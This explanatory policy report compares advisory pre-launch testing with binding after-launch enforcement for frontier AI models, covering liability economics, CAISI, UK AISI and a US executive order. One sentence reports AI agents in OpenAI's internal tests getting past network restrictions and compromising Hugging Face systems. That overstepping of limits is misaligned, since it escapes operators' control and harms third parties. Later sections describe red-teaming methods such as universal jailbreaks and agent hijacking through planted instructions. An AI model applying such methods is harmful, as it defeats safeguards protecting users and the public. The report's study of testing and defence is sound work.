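# Advisory review before launch and binding enforcement afterwards for frontier AI models

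## What is the difference between advisory review and after-the-fact enforcement?

Advisory review and after-the-fact enforcement are two ways governments try to make frontier AI models safer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it and decides when to release it. Both approaches affect who can make a developer act differently as it prepares to release a model, and when they can do so.

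In an advisory review, outsiders examine the model before launch. They can recommend changes but cannot stop the launch, although a government that conducts the review may have other powers it can use against the model. In after-the-fact enforcement, a regulator or court takes legally binding action after launch, in the form of an order, a recall, a fine or damages.

A few public bodies appear repeatedly in the evidence. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. Data-protection authorities are the national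 regulators that enforce the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. They can both advise a company before it starts a risky use of personal data and fine it afterwards.

### Timing and force

The designs differ in timing (whether the outsider acts before or after launch) and in force (whether the developer may lawfully ignore what the outsider tells it). These differences give four combinations, each with a familiar example.

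| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | Voluntary testing of AI models | Recommendations from an accident investigation |
| **Binding** | Drug approval | Product recall by order |

Voluntary testing is the usual arrangement for frontier models in Britain and the United States. UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In the United States, President Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing,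 preclearance or permits for new AI models.

Drug approval also comes before launch, but it is binding. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Once products are in use, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, but it cannot compel airlines, manufacturers or regulators to make the changes it recommends. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety defect.

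Advice before launch and enforcement afterwards are in opposite corners of this table, so they differ in both timing and force. If developers respond more to one design, either difference may be the cause. Equal responses are also hard to interpret. Suppose a hypothetical product has ten flaws, and advice after launch gets the maker to fix two of them. Giving the same advice before launch, when changes are easier to make, gets three more fixed, and so does turning the later advice into an order. Advice before launch and orders after launch would then each get five flaws fixed. An observer who saw only those two results might conclude that the choice of design makes no difference, even though earlier timing and greater force each more than doubled the number of repairs.

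Advisory review and after-the-fact enforcement differ in both timing and binding force, so it helps to compare powers that differ in only one of these. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, decides whether a company may sell a new high-risk medical device, and it can order a recall if the device later proves dangerous. Both powers bind the company, but one applies before sale and the other after. Such pairs are scarce for frontier models, so it is worth looking at data protection and product safety, where regulators have used more combinations of timing and binding force, and for longer.

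"Voluntary" can mean that a developer is free to refuse the review or that it is free to ignore the advice. Parliament or Congress could remove the first freedom and keep the second. The question remains open in Britain, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop as separate gaps in British rules. A law that filled only the first gap would make review compulsory but leave developers free to ignore the advice.

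A regulator can have binding powers and not use them. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who can halt frontier AI work, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give the example of the bank Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers, used many of them and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that at most frontier AI laboratories, an outsider today can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

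Launch is also less clearly defined than the table suggests. The American 30-day window ends when a model goes to selected partners, which may be well before its public release. Harm can occur even earlier. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. A review that begins when a developer is ready to release a model would have come too late to prevent that incident.

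### Three meanings of "afterwards"

Enforcement after the fact can follow three different events, and each asks the authorities to prove something different.

After-the-fact enforcement requires only that a product is on the market and that the regulator has a reason for concern. A worrying test result may be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a recent US case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model showing advanced cyber capabilities.

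Enforcement can follow the breach of a rule even if nobody was harmed, and the breach may come before launch. Under the GDPR, a company must analyze the risks in a written impact assessment before it begins a high-risk use of personal data. A company that skips the assessment breaks the law when it starts, and a data-protection authority can fine it without showing harm.

Enforcement can also follow harm, when an injured person sues for damages and usually has to prove both the injury and that the product caused it. This is the slowest route, and it cannot remedy some harms. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. The clearest example in AI is a developer publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can keep a copy, so a recall order will not get the copies back.

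### Five outcomes

Five outcomes can show whether advisory review or after-the-fact enforcement changed a developer's behavior: participation, changes made before release, delay, withdrawal, and lasting change in practice.

Participation is the easiest thing to count. In a voluntary review, the developer hands over its model, while under enforcement it files what the law requires and remains subject to the regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute says its technical team has tested more than 30 advanced models. In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. These totals can't be compared because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and neither shows that a developer changed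 anything. But participation has to come first, and Congressional Research Service analysts warn that the American framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

An advisory reviewer most wants the developer to make changes before release, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or holding back a feature. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment, but this figure doesn't show how many the developers fixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They think this is a better measure of control than the number of launches stopped, since frequent stops may reflect either a watchful supervisor or poor checks earlier on.

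A launch is delayed if it happens later than the developer had planned. Outsiders can tell only if they know the original date, which developers seldom publish. A 30-day review causes no delay if it runs during 30 days of internal testing that the developer had already scheduled.

Withdrawal is much more visible to users and reporters. The developer takes a model or feature off the market, permanently or until it meets some condition, either everywhere or in only one country.

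Lasting change in practice means that the developer treats its next models differently without being asked again. It is the most valuable of the five and the hardest to establish. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research on institutions, which finds that organisations sometimes adopt a structure because it makes them look legitimate and then carry on as before. A company may have a safety committee with no influence, or a policy that its staff routinely bypass. Later releases are therefore better evidence of lasting change than the existence of a policy.

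Reviewers who work before launch will rarely cause a withdrawal, and regulators who act after launch will rarely cause a fix in the version already released. Counting only withdrawals or only fixes can therefore decide in advance which approach looks more effective.

### Changed behaviour and safety

None of the five outcomes measures safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. By that definition, a change makes people safer only if it lowers one or the other.

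Many of the changes developers make in response to review or enforcement might not reduce harm. A reviewer may find a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks). The developer may then block that prompt while a reworded version still works. Or a developer may withdraw a model in one country, and its users may move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A company under pressure to show good test results could similarly choose easy tests.

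The advice itself may also be flawed. Ziosi and colleagues argue that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. If they are right, a reviewer could persuade every developer to adopt a recommended practice, and so score well on lasting change, without making the public any safer.

Advisory review can also make people safer without changing what the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work with developers: to help them strengthen their systems, and to give governments a better understanding of the risks. The American framework also includes early access for trusted partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A hospital or a bank, for example, might repair its computer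 systems because of what testers learned.

### What the developer would have done anyway

Crediting advisory review or after-the-fact enforcement with a change requires knowing what the developer would have done without it. This is hard to determine for both, and harder for advisory review.

Developers test their own models, so when outside reviewers report a flaw, the developer's staff may already know about it, and the review adds little beyond a second opinion. Counting the flaws that reviewers report can therefore overstate the review's effect. This count can also understate the effect, because a developer that expects a review may fix its worst problems before handing over the model. The reviewers then find little, even though the review prompted the fixes. Developers who volunteer may also be more careful to begin with, so comparing them with those who don't would make the review look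 more effective than it is.

The public does not hear about problems that developers fix quietly or advice they reject. Most public information about advisory review comes from developers and testing bodies, and both benefit if testing appears to work. NIST officials wrote in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements were driving "voluntary product improvements", but their announcement does not describe any.

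Official secrecy makes this worse in the United States. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to Congressional Research Service analysts. When the administration finished its new voluntary tests in August 2026, a White House official gave no immediate details on how the government would report results, Rozen (2026) wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing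 Framework*. The benchmark used to decide which models the framework covers is also secret. Mingyan Liu complains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning what advice developers received, and even less of learning what they did with it.

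Enforcement is usually better documented than advisory review. A fine or recall order tends to come with a date, a named company and a stated reason, so a list of documented changes will lean towards enforcement even if private advice does as much good. But records of enforcement are also incomplete, since nobody records the products that companies drop for fear of a penalty. Some recalls may also only formalize a decision the manufacturer had already made.

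Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories write down, before each consequential decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. With that record and the launch date planned before the review, one could often tell changes the reviewers caused from changes already under way. Without such a record, some evidence is still stronger than the rest, such as when a reviewer and a developer separately describe the same flaw and the same repair, when a company reverses a position it had defended in public until the order arrived, or when it changes its product only in the country where the regulator acted. It is hard to see why a company would have planned a change in only that country for its own reasons.

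## Why would either one change what a developer does?

A developer usually loses money when it delays a launch or holds back a feature, so it needs a reason to do either. After-the-fact enforcement gives it one by penalizing harm or rule-breaking. Economists measure this incentive by the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $100m fine faces an expected penalty of $10m, and if it cares only about money, it will spend up to $10m to avoid it. Advisory review carries no penalty of its own, so it can influence a developer only through what the developer believes or what other people might do.

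Suppose a developer could make a model safer by delaying its launch. The delay would cost $40m and cut the chance that the model causes $5bn of harm from 2% to 1%. One per cent of $5bn is $50m, so the delay prevents more expected harm than it costs. But the developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for. Assume for now that the law makes it pay whether or not it was careless, a rule known as strict liability. If it expects to pay 90% of the time, the delay saves it $45m in expected payments, which is more than the $40m cost, so it delays.

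This way of reasoning owes much to Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, described a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm h, somebody sues with probability q, and the firm can pay no more than its assets, y. The firm therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), while the best spending for society minimises x + p(x) × h. As a result, the firm takes too little care whenever it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm.

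### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984), Shavell named four factors that affect whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He compared liability with binding safety rules, but the same factors show where advice could help.

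A developer that expects to be sued and pay only half the time saves $25m on average by delaying, which is less than the $40m cost of the delay, so it launches. In this example, it launches whenever the chance of paying is below 80%. Shavell mentions health and environmental risks, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or where the harm is too dispersed for anyone to sue. Frontier models have a similar problem. Someone who attacks a hospital's computers may have used several models along with other tools, and the hospital may never learn which.

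The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for strict liability for frontier developers, adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only the laboratory has the evidence. It also complains that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the companies that operate AI systems liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor those systems.

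Courts could make up for harms that go uncompensated by awarding more in the cases that succeed. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if a firm pays for a harm h with probability q, damages of h/q restore its full incentive to take care. A developer with a 50% chance of paying would owe $10bn if held liable for a $5bn harm, and the delay would again save it $50m. This works only if the developer can pay the $10bn.

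If the developer has only $3bn to pay from, it treats any larger bill as a $3bn bill. At a 90% chance of paying, the delay saves it only $27m, so it launches. Higher damages would not change that decision because it could not pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may decide to build only because its own losses stop at $100m.

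The legal rule affects how serious this problem is. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care a court requires owes nothing. If a court would regard the delay as necessary care, the developer with $3bn compares the $40m cost of delay with an expected penalty of $54m (2% × 90% × $3bn), and it delays. Shavell showed more generally that a firm with limited assets may take proper care under negligence when it would take too little under strict liability. But negligence is harder to prove, and if that lowers the chance of payment from 90% to below two-thirds, this developer launches without the delay.

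Insurance could encourage precautions, since an insurer that can check them will charge careless firms more. A firm with few assets has less reason to buy it, though, because part of the premium pays for losses the firm would never have borne. Insurers may also be unwilling to sell it, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) suggest in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, pointing to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. A proposal on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could pay. It is modeled on the American state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails.

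Firms usually know more about the risks they create than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability, each firm acts on what it knows about its own risk. Developers generally know their own AI models better than any government does, although a government may know more about weapons or foreign attackers.

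A developer can still be wrong about its own model. Suppose a developer that would pay 90% of the time thinks the delay cuts the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. It expects the delay to save $9m, so it launches. If a reviewer convinces it that the true figure is one percentage point, it expects to save $45m and delays, without any new penalty.

In an extension of the model, Shavell considers a regulator who has information about the harm that firms lack. Firms that underestimate the harm take even less care than they would under weak liability alone, and the regulator can correct this with a stricter binding standard. A reviewer who can only share the information would correct the firms' mistake but leave liability weak, so a developer that expects to pay for harm only half the time launches even when it is perfectly informed.

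Accurate advice can also backfire. Suppose the same developer wrongly thinks the delay cuts the risk by two points. It expects to save $50m by delaying, so it delays. If a reviewer gives it the correct figure, it expects to save only $25m and launches, even though the public would have gained more from the delay than the delay cost.

Administrative cost, the remaining factor, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a reviewer has to examine every model. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for each dollar that victims receive. This factor probably matters less than the others for frontier models, since only a few companies release them and the possible harms are very large.

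A developer's expected saving from delaying a launch is the reduction in risk it believes the delay would bring, multiplied by the chance it would have to pay for the harm and by the amount it would pay. Advice can correct the developer's estimate of the risk, but if the developer faces no liability and would lose nothing else from the harm, the saving is zero whatever the reviewer says, so the developer launches.

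### Using rules and liability together

In Shavell's model, a government usually does best by using safety rules and liability together. A modest minimum standard binds the safer firms, and the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing to regulation only when the threat of damages is very weak.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They leave out bankruptcy and the chance that a firm is never sued, and assume only that a firm under a negligence rule does not know how much care a court will demand. The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology too new for anyone to be sure how much care that is.

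A firm that is slightly unsure how much care a court will require adds a safety margin, because a little more care greatly reduces its chance of losing. If the firm is very unsure, a little more care barely changes that chance, so it takes too little care, and a binding minimum helps.

Suppose a developer thinks a court might demand anything from zero to ten weeks of testing, all equally likely. If it tests for six weeks, it has a 40% chance of falling short, and each extra week would lower that by 10 percentage points. Now a regulator requires at least four weeks. The developer concludes that the court will demand between four and ten, all equally likely, so six weeks leaves a 67% chance of falling short and each extra week lowers that by about 17 points. The developer now has more reason to test for longer than six weeks, although the rule requires only four.

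Because liability adds to the effect of a minimum standard of care, Kolstad and colleagues say that regulators should set the minimum lower than if they relied on it alone. They also find that a minimum makes things worse if the firm was already taking too much care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one further premise, which they call mild. The minimum in this model is binding, so an advisory recommendation would have the same effect only if developers expected courts to treat it as a minimum.

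*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) adds the passage of time. A firm in the model tests a product, decides whether to launch it, and keeps learning about it after launch. Without regulation, the firm launches at once and never withdraws the product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The government can charge the firm damages for as long as a harmful product stays on sale, order withdrawal once the evidence is bad enough, or require approval before launch and keep the power to order withdrawal.

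Liability and withdrawal affect a firm differently before launch, even if the government sets them so that a bad product leaves the market at the same point. Damages reduce the value of having a product on sale, so the firm gives up on testing sooner. If testing is cheap, a firm that faces withdrawal without damages has a reason to launch later, because stronger evidence at launch delays the point at which it might have to withdraw. A power that regulators use only after launch can therefore change how much testing a firm does beforehand.

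The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues would use all three, because liability discourages firms from pursuing doubtful projects. If it is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, they would drop liability and make approval easier, so that firms keep testing. It is hard to say which mix suits frontier models, which might bring large benefits to outsiders but also large harms. Henry and colleagues also assume that withdrawal stops the harm, which is not true once a developer has published a model's weights.

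### Optimistic developers and unwelcome discoveries

Guerreiro and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to AI, assuming that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will do to other people. If everyone agreed about the risk, the government could get developers to make the right decisions about testing and release by charging them for whatever harm occurred. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. Charging in advance for expected harm works only if the government knows how optimistic each developer is, and developers could lower the charge by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

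The policy that succeeds in their model has two stages. The developer first releases a risky system to a limited number of users, and the regulator then reviews the results and permits or forbids a wider release. The policy works even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes and the developer could not pay for a very large harm. Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, similarly find that rules limiting extreme AI risks can do better than liability.

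Developers in the Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model sometimes run a limited release voluntarily. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. But a developer that has seen the results of a limited release may still go on to release a system the regulator would hold back, because the developer bears only part of the harm. Advisory review without liability would leave a developer in much the same position.

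One weakness of this result is that it uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the optimistic developers are right, binding approval holds back useful systems. The two-stage policy also works only if the developer can reverse a release. Otherwise, the regulator has to permit or forbid the system at the outset.

Fines and bans can also discourage a firm from learning how harmful its product is. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating its harms. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale, and needs proof of harm to impose a fine. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so a firm that finds a harm gains nothing and is fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The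 firm could avoid the ban by establishing the harm, but the fine would then take all its profit, so again it has no reason to investigate.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government that wants firms to look for problems must accept less efficient decisions after launch, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. They consider products that firms cannot easily alter, such as asbestos. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter, so it has more to gain from finding a problem early than the firm in their model does.

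Because of these weaknesses, some legal writers support regulation or other outside oversight. An article in the legal publication Lawfare gives lawsuits an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI, and says regulation is probably preferable if only one can be chosen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls for government institutions or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

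### How advice can work

An outside reviewer can give a developer information that it has no reason to look for itself. The reviewer may also have skills or secret intelligence that the developer lacks. As the worked example showed, this information changes what the developer does only if it concerns something the developer would pay for or care about.

A developer may respond to an advisory review because customers could go elsewhere if the reviewer publishes a bad result. Shavell points out that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky products, and firms would take the right amount of care without any liability. That argument applies to harms to the customers themselves. A bank choosing a coding assistant wants to know whether it leaks the bank's data, but has less reason to ask whether strangers could use the same model to design a pathogen. This pressure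 also depends on the reviewer publishing its findings, which CAISI's earlier agreements did not provide for.

Advice can also become evidence in a later lawsuit. If a reviewer warns a developer in writing that its model helps users break into computer networks, and the developer launches it unchanged, a victim who obtains the warning can show that the developer knew. Under the negligence rule described earlier, the developer would avoid liability by accepting the $40m delay. If it can pay the full $5bn, and victims might succeed only 30% of the time without the warning, its expected penalty is $30m. That is less than the cost of delay, so it launches. If the warning raises their chance to 60%, the expected penalty is $60m, and it delays.

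*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary commitments are more enforceable than people assume, and that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. But if a written report could end up in court, developers may refuse a voluntary review or ask to receive the findings only in conversation.

Finally, a developer may follow advice because it fears what the government will do otherwise. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a regulator's tools as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and penalties if that fails, and can take away the firm's licence at the top. Firms cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can go higher, so a regulator with severe powers may seldom need to use them.

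In the example, a developer that expects to pay damages half the time under strict liability would save $25m by delaying. That is less than the delay would cost, so it launches. If ignoring the reviewer also brought a 10% chance of an order suspending the model, which would cost $200m in lost sales, the expected saving from delay would rise by $20m to $45m, and the developer would delay.

The reviewer does not need the power to issue orders, as long as another part of the government has it and the developer believes officials would use it. Officials may not use it, as FINMA's handling of Credit Suisse showed. If a developer changes its plans because it fears an order, the reviewer's recommendation should not get all the credit.

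### What the example leaves out

This theory leaves out other things developers weigh, such as reputation. A public disaster can drive away customers and investors even if no court awards damages, so a developer with no legal liability may still have a reason to take advice.

Staff can also press for caution by objecting, talking to reporters or resigning, and good researchers are hard to replace. They do not always succeed. Figueroa and colleagues recall that OpenAI promised its team on long-term risks 20% of the company's computing resources, did not deliver them, and then disbanded the team.

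Competition, however, makes developers less willing to delay. The $40m cost of delay does not include the customers a developer could lose for good if a competitor launches first. Figueroa and colleagues find that when firms compete for a market that only one of them can win, each spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, although together they can spend more. A binding rule that delayed every developer by the same amount would cost each of them less than delaying alone on a reviewer's advice.

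The $5bn figure also assumes that money can make up for the harm, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when death or serious injury makes full compensation impossible, negligence liability alone falls short and the best policy may combine it with safety standards. After the worst disasters that people fear from AI, there might be no court left to award damages and no company left to pay them, so the expected penalty would do least to deter the most serious harms.

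## What has voluntary government testing changed in frontier models?

Government testers in Britain and the United States have found security flaws in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies say they fixed them. These fixes are the best-documented effect of advisory review on frontier models. Nearly all the detail comes from the two companies, and neither reports delaying or cancelling a launch because of the tests.

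### How a test works

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model, so a test begins with an agreement. The first American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to the companies' major new models before and after public release. It also planned to work with UK AISI to give feedback on possible safety improvements.

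The developer then provides access, often to versions that customers never see. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. They also need the protected version, to find out whether an attacker could get past the refusals. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it supplied models across this range. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

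Testers may also get inside information. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI's work on biological misuse gave it access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so testers could probe others separately. Anthropic showed testers its filters' scores, which helped them adjust their attacks.

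Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. In others, known as red-teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. Specialists from across the US government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, regularly gives feedback. CAISI's newest agreements also allow testing in classified settings. That may let testers check a model's answers against secret information about weapons, but it could also limit what they can tell the developer about the results.

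The testers then tell the developer what they found. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI staff met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases.

The developer decides what to do with the findings. NIST's announcements of the agreements mention no right for CAISI to require a fix or block a launch.

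### The 2026 agreements and CAISI's powers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Microsoft made an agreement with the British government at the same time. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its work with both governments will include testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards.

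By then CAISI had completed its 40-odd evaluations. NIST gave that figure right after describing work both before and after release, so CAISI may have examined fewer than 40 models before launch.

CAISI's latest change of name, from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", probably follows from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST now uses the term "SI systems". The new name did not bring binding powers, and none of the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lets the centre order a change to a model or stop a launch. The centre is to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and represent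 American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

CAISI exists because commerce secretaries have chosen to have it. A bill that two senators reintroduced in February 2026 would authorise it in law, though its task would be to promote voluntary standards, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) from Senator Todd Young's office. One supporter, in a statement collected by Young's office, puts UK AISI's staff and funding at ten times CAISI's. The supporter was arguing for more American funding, but a large gap would matter because testers need time to learn a system. Anthropic found that sustained work with the same outside teams uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did. CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, left within months of taking over, and the head of NIST became acting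 director, CyberScoop reported.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing. It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

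Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. They can also ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, which they could not easily work out themselves because the process is classified. Finally, they can work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still comply. The order does not describe a stage at which the government recommends changes to the model, although agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". It is better suited to preparing the government and other defenders for a powerful model than to improving the model. It does not authorise mandatory licensing.

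An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 as the only significant difference between the two versions. Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites. Sacks favoured a light touch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the most capable models, and the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary wanted roughly what the order became. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the final version "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

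The shorter 30-day window may limit what testers can get changed. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for about three months, from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, and the repairs came from repeated rounds of attacking and fixing the safeguards. A tester with 30 days could still find a flaw but would have less time to check whether the repair worked. Congressional Research Service analysts also warned that the review might be too short to identify potential risks.

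*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it. A few days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense if these models are also much less capable, but outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is secret.

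In mid-September, the government released 132 pages of records in response to the Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit. The framework itself was still unpublished, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw the records, wrote that they revealed it only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

### What OpenAI fixed

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to.

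CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says CAISI reported it immediately and the company fixed it within one business day.

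CAISI's advice was not binding, but OpenAI's description suggests that CAISI found the flaws after launch. The episode therefore shows that a developer will act on voluntary advice, but it is weaker evidence about advice given before launch. It was also an easy case, because the repair took a day, so it probably cost far less than the $40m delay in the earlier example, and the people at risk were OpenAI's own customers, who could have left.

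UK AISI's work on biological misuse is a harder test, since most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the company. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests instead of one, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to these reports, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for dangerous content. In one group of cases, UK AISI found settings that let malicious inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration.

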